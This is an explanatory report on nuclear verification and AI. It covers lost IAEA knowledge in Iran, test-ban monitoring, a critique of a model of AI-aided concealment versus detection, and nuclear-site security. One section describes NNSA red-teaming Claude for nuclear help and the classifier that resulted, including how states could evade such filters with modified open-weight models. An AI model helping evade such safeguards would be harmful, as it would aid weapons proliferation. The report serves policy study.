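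Even so, a government at war was able to restrict what most outsiders could see of the sites it had bombed. The IAEA needs the inspected state's consent to install a camera, and it may need another government's goodwill to get a satellite image. That government may have its own reasons to hide something. Contracts with satellite companies in several countries would reduce that risk.

### Can the agency mend a broken record?

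Once inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge, later images cannot fill the gap. If the IAEA began receiving perfect pictures of every tunnel entrance at Isfahan tomorrow, they would show what leaves from then on, but not what happened in the previous 17 months. Archived pictures are of limited help, because a satellite that passes once a day leaves almost 24 hours in which a truck can come and go unseen. Even a picture that catches the truck does not reveal its load.

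Inspectors can repair the record only by going back to measure the uranium again. The IAEA says the loss of continuity of knowledge about the uranium stock urgently needs attention, but that it will never restore the lost knowledge about centrifuges. It can compare any uranium it finds with a good estimate from 13 June 2025. It has no such baseline for centrifuges, because Iran has been making them out of its sight since 2021. Inspectors could count every centrifuge that Iran shows them and still not know how many others exist.

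The bombing may also have made the uranium harder to account for. If a container burst, the uranium hexafluoride would have reacted with moisture in the air and left a residue on rubble and walls, and inspectors could recover and measure only part of it. They would have to judge whether the missing material was in the rubble or somewhere else. About 9.5 per cent of the uranium-235 in the stock enriched to 60 per cent is one significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so an uncertainty of that size would be enough to conceal a bomb's worth of material.

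The gap in the IAEA's knowledge has also lasted longer than the warning time that safeguards are meant to give. The agency estimates a conversion time of one to three weeks for this kind of material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge for a year and a half. Inspectors therefore could not have discovered a diversion in time, although this doesn't mean that Iran has built a weapon.

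### Where remote sensing is the normal method

Remote monitoring works much better for nuclear tests, because an explosion sends out energy that crosses borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for it already runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations. They use four techniques:

- 170 seismic stations record waves passing through the ground.
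- 60 infrasound stations record sound in the air that is too low for people to hear.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, where it can travel thousands of kilometres.
- 80 radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test.

Seismic stations are normally the first to detect an underground explosion. Its P waves arrive before its slower S waves, and the delay shows how far away the source is. If the S waves arrive 100 seconds later, the source is about 1,000 kilometres away. Computers combine arrival times from several stations to work out where and when the event happened. They also compare different kinds of wave to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping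 along a fault. For the same strength of P wave, an explosion generally produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake.

Infrasound and hydroacoustic data help detect explosions in the air or sea, and can help distinguish a mining blast at the surface from an event deep underground. Neither these data nor seismic data can prove that an explosion was nuclear. For that, analysts need radioactive traces such as xenon. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so a detection alone is not enough. Analysts use weather records to calculate where the air at a station could have come from, then check whether its path and timing fit the seismic event. The network found no matching xenon after North Korea's test in May 2009. After the test in February 2013, a station in Japan picked up matching xenon 55 days later.

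#### What machine learning adds

The network records so many earthquakes that computers have to do the first sorting. The older software built up events by grouping signals that seemed to belong together. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) describes a program that first uses past data to learn how often events occur in each region, how waves travel and how likely each station is to detect them. The program then searches for the set of events that best explains all the signals, taking into account stations that should have detected an event but did not.

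NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the software then in use, and found some that human analysts had overlooked. This is a more convincing test than the ones for safeguards cameras, because earthquakes happen every day and analysts can compare the program's results with records from other seismic networks. Countries have also carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, so researchers know what a real one looks like, but they have no comparable set of examples of nuclear material being diverted.

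Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in 2025 that an earthquake can mask an explosion. They ran an advanced detector on combined recordings of explosions and earthquakes. It found a buried explosion equivalent to 1.7 tons of TNT 97 per cent of the time when the ground was otherwise quiet, but only 37 per cent of the time when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the explosion.

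The result overturned a common belief that earthquakes could not hide an explosion well. But the Hiroshima bomb was nearly 10,000 times as powerful as a 1.7-ton explosion, and waves from a blast that size are much harder to hide. A state also cannot know when a suitable earthquake will happen. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about very small tests than about a test of a full-sized bomb.

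Even the test-ban treaty does not rely on remote sensing alone. Once it is in force, a member will be able to request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event. The treaty's designers assumed that inspectors would use data from the monitoring network to decide where to go.

### Do remote tools give states an excuse?

Remote tools preserve some knowledge. Without satellites, the IAEA would have had to rely on Iran and the countries bombing it to describe the damage. It would also have had no specific reason to ask about the Isfahan tunnels in February 2026. A request based on satellite images of vehicles on specific dates is harder to dismiss than a general demand for access.

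A state could still argue that inspectors are unnecessary because satellites and cameras already monitor its sites. Other governments might accept this if a visit would be expensive or likely to cause a dispute. The danger is greatest when the images look reassuring, because a building with no visible activity draws no attention even if someone is enriching uranium inside.

Iran provides little evidence for this worry. It has not offered remote monitoring in place of inspections, and in 2022 it removed the cameras. Iran says it is refusing access because of the attacks. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead under American threats to bomb its nuclear facilities again. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman criticised the agency for failing to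 name the "military aggression" as the main cause of the disruption. The four Western powers reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Grossi says Iran cannot make its legal obligations depend on the removal of threats.

Iran's fear is partly that information about its nuclear programme will leak. It complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for details of the programme, and stressed the need for confidentiality. A camera on the uranium would not remove that fear, because Iran might expect the uranium's location to reach a military planner whether a person or a machine reported it. Encryption can protect the data in transit, but Iran would still have to trust whoever receives it.

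The board's delays are a better reason for concern than anything Iran has said about satellites. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but repeatedly put off reporting this to the UN Security Council. In the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a September statement, the four powers said the delays were meant to give Iran time to cooperate, and proposed a resolution to report Iran to the Council. Satellite images may have made the board feel safer about waiting, although nothing in the statement suggests this.

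The IAEA has encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. Remote equipment could help, provided inspectors first measured the uranium and then sealed it. Cameras and sensors could then cover much of the time until the next visit, and an agreement could require an inspection within days if the data stopped. If Iran allowed only seals on the tunnel entrances, the agency could tell whether anyone went in or out afterwards, but not how much uranium was inside.

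## Will AI help states hide a weapons programme faster than it helps others find it?

The IAEA knows which tunnels it wants to see at Isfahan, but if a state started a weapons programme at a site unknown to inspectors, they would first have to find it. AI could help such a state do research, buy equipment and materials, and run its plants, but it could also help others detect the programme. Nobody can yet say which side will gain more, mainly because nobody has measured how much AI helps a state to hide. In a mathematical model of the race between hiding and detection, the result depends heavily on that unmeasured quantity.

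### Two scores and a gap

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, give each side a score that changes over time. *P* is a state's ability to pursue a nuclear weapon unnoticed, and *D* is the ability of inspectors and foreign intelligence services to notice. The difference between them is the relative advantage index:

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

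Allison and Herzog set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 for 2025. These values have no unit and reflect what they take to be the consensus, that detection is well ahead at present.

*P* covers AI together with 3D printing, precision machine tools and simulation software. Companies keep improving these because they sell, whatever the effect on proliferation. Allison and Herzog therefore expect *P* to follow an S-curve, which climbs ever faster at first and flattens as it nears a limit:

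*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

Here *t* is the number of years since 2025 and *g* is the growth rate. The limit of 120 stands for shortages of material and other physical obstacles that software cannot remove.

*D* rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a shock, as when the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to the Model Additional Protocol. In the ordinary case, *D* rises by 5 points in year three and by 4 in year seven, reaching 59.

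The gap between the scores determines the chance of detecting a secret attempt to build a weapon:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

If detection is 10 points ahead, the chance is about 98 per cent. If the scores are level it is 55 per cent, and if hiding is 10 points ahead it is about 12 per cent. It never falls below 10 per cent, because even a very careful state might give itself away. (An earlier formula in the article has a sign reversed, which would make a programme easier to find the better the state was at hiding it.)

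Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten technically advanced NPT members has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret weapons programme in any year. This gives 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years.

### The slow case, step by step

In the slowest of three growth scenarios, *g* is 0.23, which on its own would double *P* every three years. *D* stands at 55 from year three to year seven, and *P* reaches that level after

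*t* = ln(5 / (120/55 − 1)) / 0.23 ≈ 6.3 years

Until then, states detect almost every attempt. The upgrade in year seven takes *D* to 59, but by then *P* is already at 60, so hiding stays ahead for the remaining 3.7 years of the decade. During that time about nine attempts in ten escape:

0.05 × 0.9 × 3.7 ≈ 0.17 undetected attempts

This is an average. It corresponds to a 16 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years (1 − e^(−0.17)).

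Allison and Herzog repeat the calculation for two faster growth rates, and run each of the three rates with and without a "moonshot" programme of investment in detection, which gives six scenarios. The moonshot consists of three upgrades, worth 12, 10 and 10 points, in years one, three and six. It raises *D* to 82 and makes the chance of detection respond more sharply to the gap. They then run all six scenarios again with an added incentive, under which up to four times as many governments try to hide a programme once hiding has a large lead.

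| Growth of *P* | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, added incentive | Moonshot, added incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (doubling in 3 years) | 0.17 | under 0.01 | 0.17 | under 0.01 |
| Medium (25 months) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fast (7 months) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The figures are the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years. The worst, 1.44, means a 76 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt. The columns with the added incentive are the least reliable. With the parameter values printed in the article, the formulas give about 0.19, 0.42 and 1.3 for ordinary upgrades instead of 0.17, 0.36 and 1.44. Either way, the added incentive makes little difference if *P* grows slowly but a large difference if it grows fast.

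Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should invest in detection early, and that this will be enough if the technology improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they expect better results from restricting the technology and from giving states less reason to want a bomb.

### Why the moonshot fails in the fast case

In the fast case, the moonshot, a large and expensive programme of investment, reduces the expected number of undetected attempts only from 0.40 to 0.39. This follows almost entirely from two numbers that Allison and Herzog chose: the moonshot takes *D* to 82, but *P* can rise to 120. If *P* approaches its ceiling within the decade, it has to overtake *D* on the way. In the fast case it overtakes *D* after 1.4 years and is above 100 by the second upgrade. Even if governments installed all three upgrades on the first day, *P* would pass 82 after two years, and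 the expected number of undetected attempts would still be about 0.36.

A lower ceiling would reverse the result. If physical obstacles stopped *P* at 70, the same formulas would give about 0.38 undetected attempts with ordinary upgrades and 0.04 with the moonshot. Allison and Herzog tried other ceilings, from 100 to 140, but all were above 82. Their finding that detection cannot keep up with very fast AI therefore depends on their assumption about how far physical obstacles limit a secret programme, which their critics dispute.

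The moonshot's success in the slow case also depends on a chosen number. *P* passes 82 after about 10.3 years, just after the calculation stops. Over 20 years, with no further upgrades and no added incentive, the moonshot would leave about 0.43 undetected attempts, compared with 0.62 without it, a reduction of 30 per cent instead of 98 per cent. In effect, the moonshot gives governments about four more years to prepare further upgrades.

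If growth is slow, all three upgrades could wait until year four with almost no increase in the risk, because *P* does not come close to 50 before then. Governments would have to act early only because they do not know how fast growth will be.

### What the other assumptions do

With a starting lead of 30 points, the formula gives a better than 99.99 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme today. That is hard to believe, because inspectors missed Iraq's programme for years and the IAEA still does not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. Allison and Herzog chose the steepness of their curve to match the IAEA's aim of detecting about 90 per cent of significant diversions, but in the formula a 90 per cent chance corresponds to a lead of only about 5 points. If *P* began at 45 instead of 20, the slow case would produce about 0.41 undetected attempts, as many as the published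 fast case. They describe their results as robust as long as detection starts ahead. That may be true of the ranking of the scenarios, but the numbers depend on the size of the starting lead.

The growth rates also come from other technologies rather than from measurements of hiding. The slow rate matches the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images. The medium rate is based on the 25 months between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3, and the fast rate on the observation that some AI abilities have been doubling every seven months. A state's ability to conceal an enrichment plant does not improve at the same rate as an AI model's ability in mathematics.

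Allison and Herzog also assume that AI continuously speeds up *P* but not *D*, although an analyst can use the same commercial AI as a proliferator. If *D* followed the same S-curve, rising from 50 towards 120, it would stay ahead of *P* throughout the fast case, though by a shrinking margin, and the expected number of undetected attempts would fall from 0.40 to about 0.13. Allison and Herzog treat the two sides differently because verification agencies can leave promising software idle for years while they validate it and negotiate with governments. The IAEA's experience with camera software, which it has authorised at only a handful of plants, supports this reasoning, but intelligence agencies may well move faster.

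Some of the assumptions probably exaggerate the danger. There is only one chance to detect each attempt, and it depends on the scores when the attempt starts. A real programme would take years, and a 10 per cent chance of detection in each of five years would give about a 41 per cent chance overall. However, the attempt rate may be too low. Allison and Herzog support it by counting the secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024, which leaves out any that nobody discovered.

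One recommendation rests on an error. The article says raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fast cases. In the formula, risk is proportional to one minus that minimum, so the change would reduce the risk by only about 6 per cent. To halve it, the minimum would have to rise to 55 per cent.

Allison and Herzog present the index as a way of organising the argument, not as a forecast, and it has some value for that purpose. In the index, each year in which hiding is ahead of detection adds about 0.045 undetected attempts, or up to four times that if more governments are tempted. Halving the number of governments that want to try would halve the risk in every scenario, however fast the technology moves. This makes security guarantees and diplomacy a safer choice than any particular sensor, if they work. None of the scenarios tests whether they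 do, or whether restrictions on technology would slow *P*.

### Detectors respond

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, expects AI to have little net effect. The paper divides the spread of a technology into four stages. A state has to get hold of the technology (diffusion), put it to use (adoption) and fit it into an existing programme (integration). Other states can then try to contain or reverse the effects, for example through arms control or stronger norms (stabilisation). They can also hinder diffusion with export controls, sabotage or better monitoring. A technology can fail to help a proliferator at any of these stages, and people who worry about AI tend to look only at diffusion.

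The main example is the network of A.Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European enrichment company Urenco for Pakistan's programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The case is a strong test of whether easier access to technology speeds up proliferation. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp that Pakistan's eventual centrifuge took six years to develop, while countries that designed their own simpler machines took two on average. Urenco had already abandoned the design Khan stole, the plans were incomplete, and nobody from Urenco was available to explain the design choices. Libya and Iran had the same difficulties.

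The network also made its customers easier to catch. They all needed the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. By 2000, American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory and had the ship carrying it stopped. Knowledge of the equipment later helped those who sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant.

Montgomery is too generous in calling the overall result a success for non-proliferation. Pakistan got its bomb, and North Korea later built centrifuges based on one of Khan's better designs, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium from a separate effort. Iran's programme was slow, but it produced the stock of near-weapons-grade uranium that inspectors can no longer find. The case shows that buying a shortcut can delay a state's weapons programme by years without stopping it.

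AI could lead a weapons programme to repeat Khan's mistakes or help it avoid them. A team that cannot recognise a model's confident but wrong answer may lose months, somewhat as it would with an incomplete set of plans. A more reliable model might have recommended a simpler machine to Pakistan's engineers. Allison and Herzog add that AI differs from centrifuges because almost every country already has people who use it at work. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone operations. But those hobbyists were already doing something very similar to flying drones in a war, whereas using a chatbot at work is not much like running an enrichment plant.

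Allison and Herzog's calculation leaves out how other states react, since it has detectors improving on fixed dates whatever proliferators do. Montgomery argues that a gain on one side usually provokes a response from the other. If detectors always recovered within two years of falling behind, even the fast case would produce only about 0.09 undetected attempts, leaving aside the added incentive. But governments can respond only to what they notice, and the reforms after Iraq followed a war that happened to expose the programme. If AI helped a state hide its programme, it would also delay the discovery that prompts others to catch up.

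The evidence that AI helps find hidden weapons programmes is also thin. Montgomery cites a study in which software searched news articles for signs of proliferation and failed to spot known risks. Allison and Herzog report that software that analyses thermal satellite images has shown early promise, but note that states deliberately obscure the signs it looks for.

### Skills that nobody can write down

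Montgomery's argument relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words. Reading about how to ride a bicycle, for example, does not enable anyone to ride one. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes a programme that lost a number of centrifuges, and probably weeks of work, while discovering a simple workshop precaution by trial and error. According to the article, most of the explicit knowledge a programme needs is available, and tacit knowledge makes the difference between success and failure.

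The example also shows the limits of the argument, because the engineers worked it out in weeks rather than years. Tacit knowledge is a serious barrier when a programme needs hundreds of such lessons and has nobody to teach them. A chatbot might supply some of these lessons, since experienced people have written down more of their craft than they realise, but it cannot give a programme's staff hands-on practice.

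Knowledge is only part of what a state needs. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives what the article calls an incomplete list of requirements:

- enriched uranium or plutonium, and plants to process it
- physicists, chemists and specialists in materials and electronics
- computing power and money
- institutions able to manage a very large construction project
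- somewhere to build and test a device

AI can do some of the specialists' work and make the computing more useful, but it helps little with the rest of the list. Even 3D printing, which Allison and Herzog expect to make plants smaller and less conspicuous, leaves traces. Montgomery points out that a hall of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one of ordinary centrifuges, and that orders for special printing materials could be a warning, as orders for metal tubes once were.

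Most nuclear specialists seem to take a similar view. For *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), researchers spent a year interviewing and surveying experts about AI and weapons of mass destruction over the next five to ten years. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the nuclear questions. They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps those who already have expertise, data and money much more than it helps beginners. Some interviewees said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot act on the answers.

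The experts were a small group, mostly from the United States and allied countries, and a US defence agency paid for the study. They were judging the AI of 2025, which newer models have overtaken. Bajema and Zarka say their conclusion might change if robots could do hands-on work, or if AI mastered the underlying physics and chemistry or advanced science by itself. They also think that AI combined with 3D printing and robotics could eventually shorten a weapons programme and help it avoid detection.

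Bajema and Zarka are less reassuring about states than about terrorists. A government with its own scientists, secret data and computers can train AI for a particular task, while a small group has to use whatever is on the market. The countries that gain most from AI may therefore be those that already have nuclear weapons or could build them quickly. For countries that could build them quickly, the main barrier has long been the decision to do so. Bajema and Zarka criticise much of the writing on AI and weapons for studying what people could do and ignoring whether they want to.

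### What do current AI models add?

Little public evidence bears directly on this question. AI companies have published much more about biological weapons than about nuclear ones. In the weapons section of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, for example, the risk scenarios and tests are mainly biological. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Nuclear attack is not on that list, probably because even with AI a terrorist would still need uranium or plutonium.

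Secrecy is another reason for the gap. A company cannot easily test whether its AI gives away nuclear secrets, because it is not allowed to know them. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous help from Claude, but it gives no results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much Claude could have helped a weapons programme.

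The tests led to a filter, which Anthropic announced in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with people who lack a security clearance, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. Because the agency could not share secrets and the company could not share users' conversations, they tested the classifier on several hundred invented prompts. It caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall.

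These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying:

share of worrying prompts = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear matters are innocent, so false alarms are a much bigger problem than the test suggests. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 of them were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of those 80, yet it would raise 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless real conversations. Anthropic found false alarms once its classifier was running, when people asked about nuclear weapons because of news from the Middle East. Software that then reviewed groups of flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless.

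The 5.2 per cent that the classifier missed is less worrying than it sounds, because a weapons programme would need help many times over months, and each conversation gives Anthropic another chance to notice. The classifier also caught Anthropic staff who were testing Claude with dangerous questions and did not know the classifier was in place. But at that stage the company was applying it to only part of Claude's traffic.

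#### Who is the filter for?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers the filter security theatre. The institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* summarises the objection: a language model is only as good as its training data, and if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, a classifier has nothing to protect.

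Khlaaf is right that a model cannot repeat a secret it never learned. But a weapons programme also needs a lot of ordinary engineering and organisation, and much of the science is in the open literature. An AI model could help by finding, explaining and combining this public material. The filter can also help identify users who keep asking worrying questions, who may be worth investigating whether or not the model's answers are any good.

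AI could also help someone steal nuclear weapons secrets. Bajema and Zarka warn that as weapons laboratories digitise their records, those records become a target for AI-assisted hacking. Herzog, Berke and colleagues note in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (2026) that Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. A filter that looks for nuclear questions would not detect requests for help with hacking that don't mention nuclear weapons.

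The bigger weakness is that governments do not have to use Claude. The filter can stop or expose individuals and small groups, who would struggle to get nuclear material anyway. A state with a serious programme can download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run, and adapt it on its own computers, where no company can monitor it. Anthropic said it would share its method with other leading developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but adoption is voluntary and a state can remove any safeguard from a model it runs itself. Allison and Herzog therefore want export controls to cover open-weight models that a state could adapt for weapons work. These controls could cover only future models, because nobody can recall files that people have already copied.

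Controls on nuclear material and specialised equipment do not have this problem, because neither can be downloaded. Montgomery recommends helping countries that are adopting new manufacturing technologies but have weak export controls, and checking how buyers use the machines they import. If physical obstacles are what keep *P* below its ceiling, measures like these may do more than chatbot filters.

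Bajema and Zarka also want regular tests of how much the leading AI models help a weapons programme, compared with a baseline. Such tests could replace the guessed growth rate of *P* with a measured one, although governments would probably keep the nuclear results secret.

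## Does AI make nuclear facilities easier to protect or easier to attack?

Terrorists and criminals are very unlikely to build an enrichment plant, so they would have to steal nuclear material or sabotage a site that holds it. AI helps attackers most with hacking and impersonation, by making familiar methods faster and cheaper. It helps them much less with getting through physical barriers. AI also gives guards new ways to search camera footage and sensor data, but there is little public evidence of how well these work. Drones hit several nuclear sites in 2026, though accounts of the attacks do not mention AI.

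### The layers of protection

A nuclear site has several layers of security so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. Visible precautions deter people from attacking. Sensors detect those who try anyway, fences and doors delay them, and guards respond. Operators also limit what any employee can do alone and protect the computers that run the other layers.

An alarm has to come early enough for the guards to arrive:

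delay remaining when the alarm sounds > guards' response time

AI is most useful for protecting a nuclear facility when it detects intruders earlier. Suppose an intruder needs ten minutes to get from the outer fence to a store of nuclear material, and the guards need six minutes to reach the store. An alarm at the fence leaves the guards four minutes to spare, but an alarm at the last door, when the intruder needs only two more minutes, comes too late however accurate it is.

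In *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025), Anita Nilsson, a former head of nuclear security at the IAEA, considers how both attackers and defenders could use AI. Sample and Eggers (2020) do the same in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States. The review predates today's models, but many of the weaknesses it lists come from the way machine learning works. The table combines examples from both sources with some general ones.

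| Layer | What AI or autonomy adds to defence | What it adds to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deter | A higher chance of being caught | Attempts from a distance, at little personal risk |
| Detect | Faster recognition of people and vehicles | False images or identity data that fool the software |
| Delay | Simulations that reveal the weakest route in | Estimates of how long barriers will hold; drones that fly over fences |
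| Respond | One shared picture of events for all the guards | Diversions that exploit the software's priorities |
| Control of insiders | Alerts about unusual behaviour | Convincing impersonation of a colleague or manager |
| Computer security | Faster discovery of intruders and weak points | Faster intrusion, and new ways to corrupt AI that the plant uses |

AI has the least effect on the delay layer, the physical barriers that slow an intruder. Nilsson considers whether an uncrewed vehicle or drone could pass several checkpoints to reach a vital area, where sabotage could release radioactive material, and says the task "appears overwhelming". Robots have improved since then, but they would still have to get through the same barriers.

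### How many false alarms?

A plant sensor can give a wrong reading because it is wearing out or someone has tampered with it. Sample and Eggers describe joint work by their laboratory and the University of Pittsburgh that uses AI to find reactor anomalies and sensors that have drifted. Such software generally learns how readings relate to each other, for example how a pump's flow affects the temperature downstream. It predicts each reading from the others and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs too much from the prediction. This makes sabotage harder to hide, because an attacker who falsifies one reading also has to make the related readings match.

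Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a saboteur to make small changes undetected. A plant with 1,000 sensors, each read once a minute, produces 1.44 million readings a day. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off about 3,900 times a day with nothing wrong. At four it would go off about 90 times a day, and at five less than once. Sample and Eggers say that false alarms often hinder this kind of detection, but give no rate.

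They report the same problem with screening for insiders. The software builds a profile of how each person normally uses the plant's computers and flags departures from it. People vary so much that early versions often flagged harmless behaviour. Suppose one of a plant's 1,000 workers is planning a theft, and each month the software has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the thief and a 1 per cent chance of flagging anyone else. It would flag about ten innocent people a month, and only about 8 per cent of its flags would be right. If the errors were random, about 110 innocent workers would be flagged at least once within a year.

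A flag may still be a useful reason to check an access record, but it is not grounds for accusing anyone. Older precautions, such as requiring two people to be present to open a store, avoid the problem because they do not depend on guessing who is dishonest.

If thieves get material out, radiation monitors at borders offer another chance to find it. But ceramics, fertiliser and patients recently treated with radioactive drugs can also set off the monitors. At a port that scans 5,000 containers a day, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means 50 extra inspections daily. Software can compare the energies of the gamma rays with known patterns to rule out innocent sources, which would reduce that number. Heavy shielding can still hide material from the monitors, as it does with fuel in a closed cask.

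Measured error rates for AI in any of these jobs are hard to find. Operators have a reason to keep them secret, since a published miss rate would help an attacker. But without independent tests, governments and the public have to rely on suppliers' promises.

### Drones over nuclear sites

In November 2025 drones flew near the Borssele nuclear plant in the Netherlands at about 500 metres, and possibly through its no-fly zone, according to official messages described in NL Times' *Unknown drones entered Borssele nuclear plant no-fly zone last year* (2026). The plant's operator said there had been no risk to safe operation. Three days earlier, people had reported drones over the Doel plant in Belgium. In July 2026 a resident reported at least seven drones near the Gösgen plant in Switzerland, and a spokesperson there called the threat "negligible", according to Hooper's *Mysterious drones spotted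 flying over nuclear power plant* (2026).

It is unclear how many such sightings were drones. Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026), in *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, compiled 144 reported incidents between August 2024 and February 2026, excluding those they attributed to hobbyists or the war in Ukraine. The monthly average rose from four to 22.5 in the last four months of 2025. They think it highly likely that Russia ran a drone campaign, though no government had publicly blamed it for one. Among nuclear sites, they found the clearest pattern at air bases thought to host American nuclear bombs, rather than at power stations.

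Edwards and colleagues also cite a Dutch investigation of 61 sightings in 11 countries, which found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. This figure does not measure the performance of any detector. They reply that Europe's radars were so poor at tracking small, low-flying drones that many real ones would have gone unconfirmed too. That is reasonable, but it makes the sightings weak evidence for or against the presence of such drones. They add that frequent false reports would suit a Russian plan to create confusion, but that argument could be used to make almost any result support their view.

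Better detectors would help to settle the matter. They can combine radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers with software to distinguish drones from birds and aircraft. Belgium has a €50 million anti-drone plan (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Belgium doubles down on drone defenses following mystery flights*). Operators would need to know what normally flies nearby to judge whether such systems work. The Danish military's review in June 2026 found that Denmark lacked this baseline when it assessed its sightings.

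#### When the drones carried explosives

There is no doubt about the drones that hit nuclear sites in 2026.

| Date | Site | What the drone hit |
|---|---|---|
| May | Barakah power plant, United Arab Emirates | A generator outside the inner perimeter |
| 7 June | Spent-fuel store near Chernobyl, Ukraine | The building that receives fuel, including the IAEA's safeguards office |
| August, three hits in a week | Zaporizhzhia power plant, Ukraine | Places near a cooling facility and in the spent-fuel storage area, and a sprinkler system |
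| 9 November | Zaporizhzhia | An electrician on the way to work, who died |

World Nuclear News describes the first two in *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) and *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026). *IAEA*, a Norwegian news item from Teknisk Ukeblad, describes the August hits, and Katola (2026) reports the death in *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*. Radiation levels stayed normal or stable after the strikes on buildings and equipment.

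These attacks show that a drone can cause trouble without reaching a vital area. The fire at Barakah cut off outside power to one of the four reactors, which had to rely on emergency diesel generators. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, about 1 per cent of full power a few hours later, so the cooling pumps still need electricity. An IAEA mission found that staff had restored outside power quickly, but recommended making such infrastructure more resilient. The Zaporizhzhia plant, whose six reactors have all been shut down since 2022, had lost outside power 18 times by June 2026, once for 15 hours.

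Air defences intercepted two of the three drones that entered the Emirates. Even a much higher interception rate may not be enough against a large number of drones. If defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, at least one drone in a group of ten will get through about 65 per cent of the time. Autonomy could make defence harder, because one person could launch more autonomous drones than they could fly by remote control, and a drone that steers itself may not emit the radio signals that some detectors rely on. Thick walls, spare generators and widely separated power lines would help against both piloted and autonomous drones. Grossi has suggested that plants may need to reconsider the layout of their external power lines.

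### Can hackers reach the reactor?

A hacker who breaks into one of a nuclear plant's computer systems does not normally gain control of the others, because operators try to keep them apart, for example with links that let data out but nothing in. The business network handles tasks such as email, pay and purchasing. Other systems run the plant's equipment, safety systems shut the reactor down if something goes wrong, and cameras and door locks have their own computers. Stolen passwords or a worker's laptop might still help an attacker get from one system to another.

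An attack that never reaches the safety systems can still stop a plant. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, an earlier British risk assessment, describes a cyberattack that could lead to a precautionary controlled shutdown. The 2026 edition has a similar scenario, in which disruption lasts until investigators show that critical systems are unaffected. Pashby (2026), in *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, quotes the operator EDF as stressing that the scenario is not a safety failure. The Record reports that Britain's cyber agency considered the most likely disruptive threat to the sector to be ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

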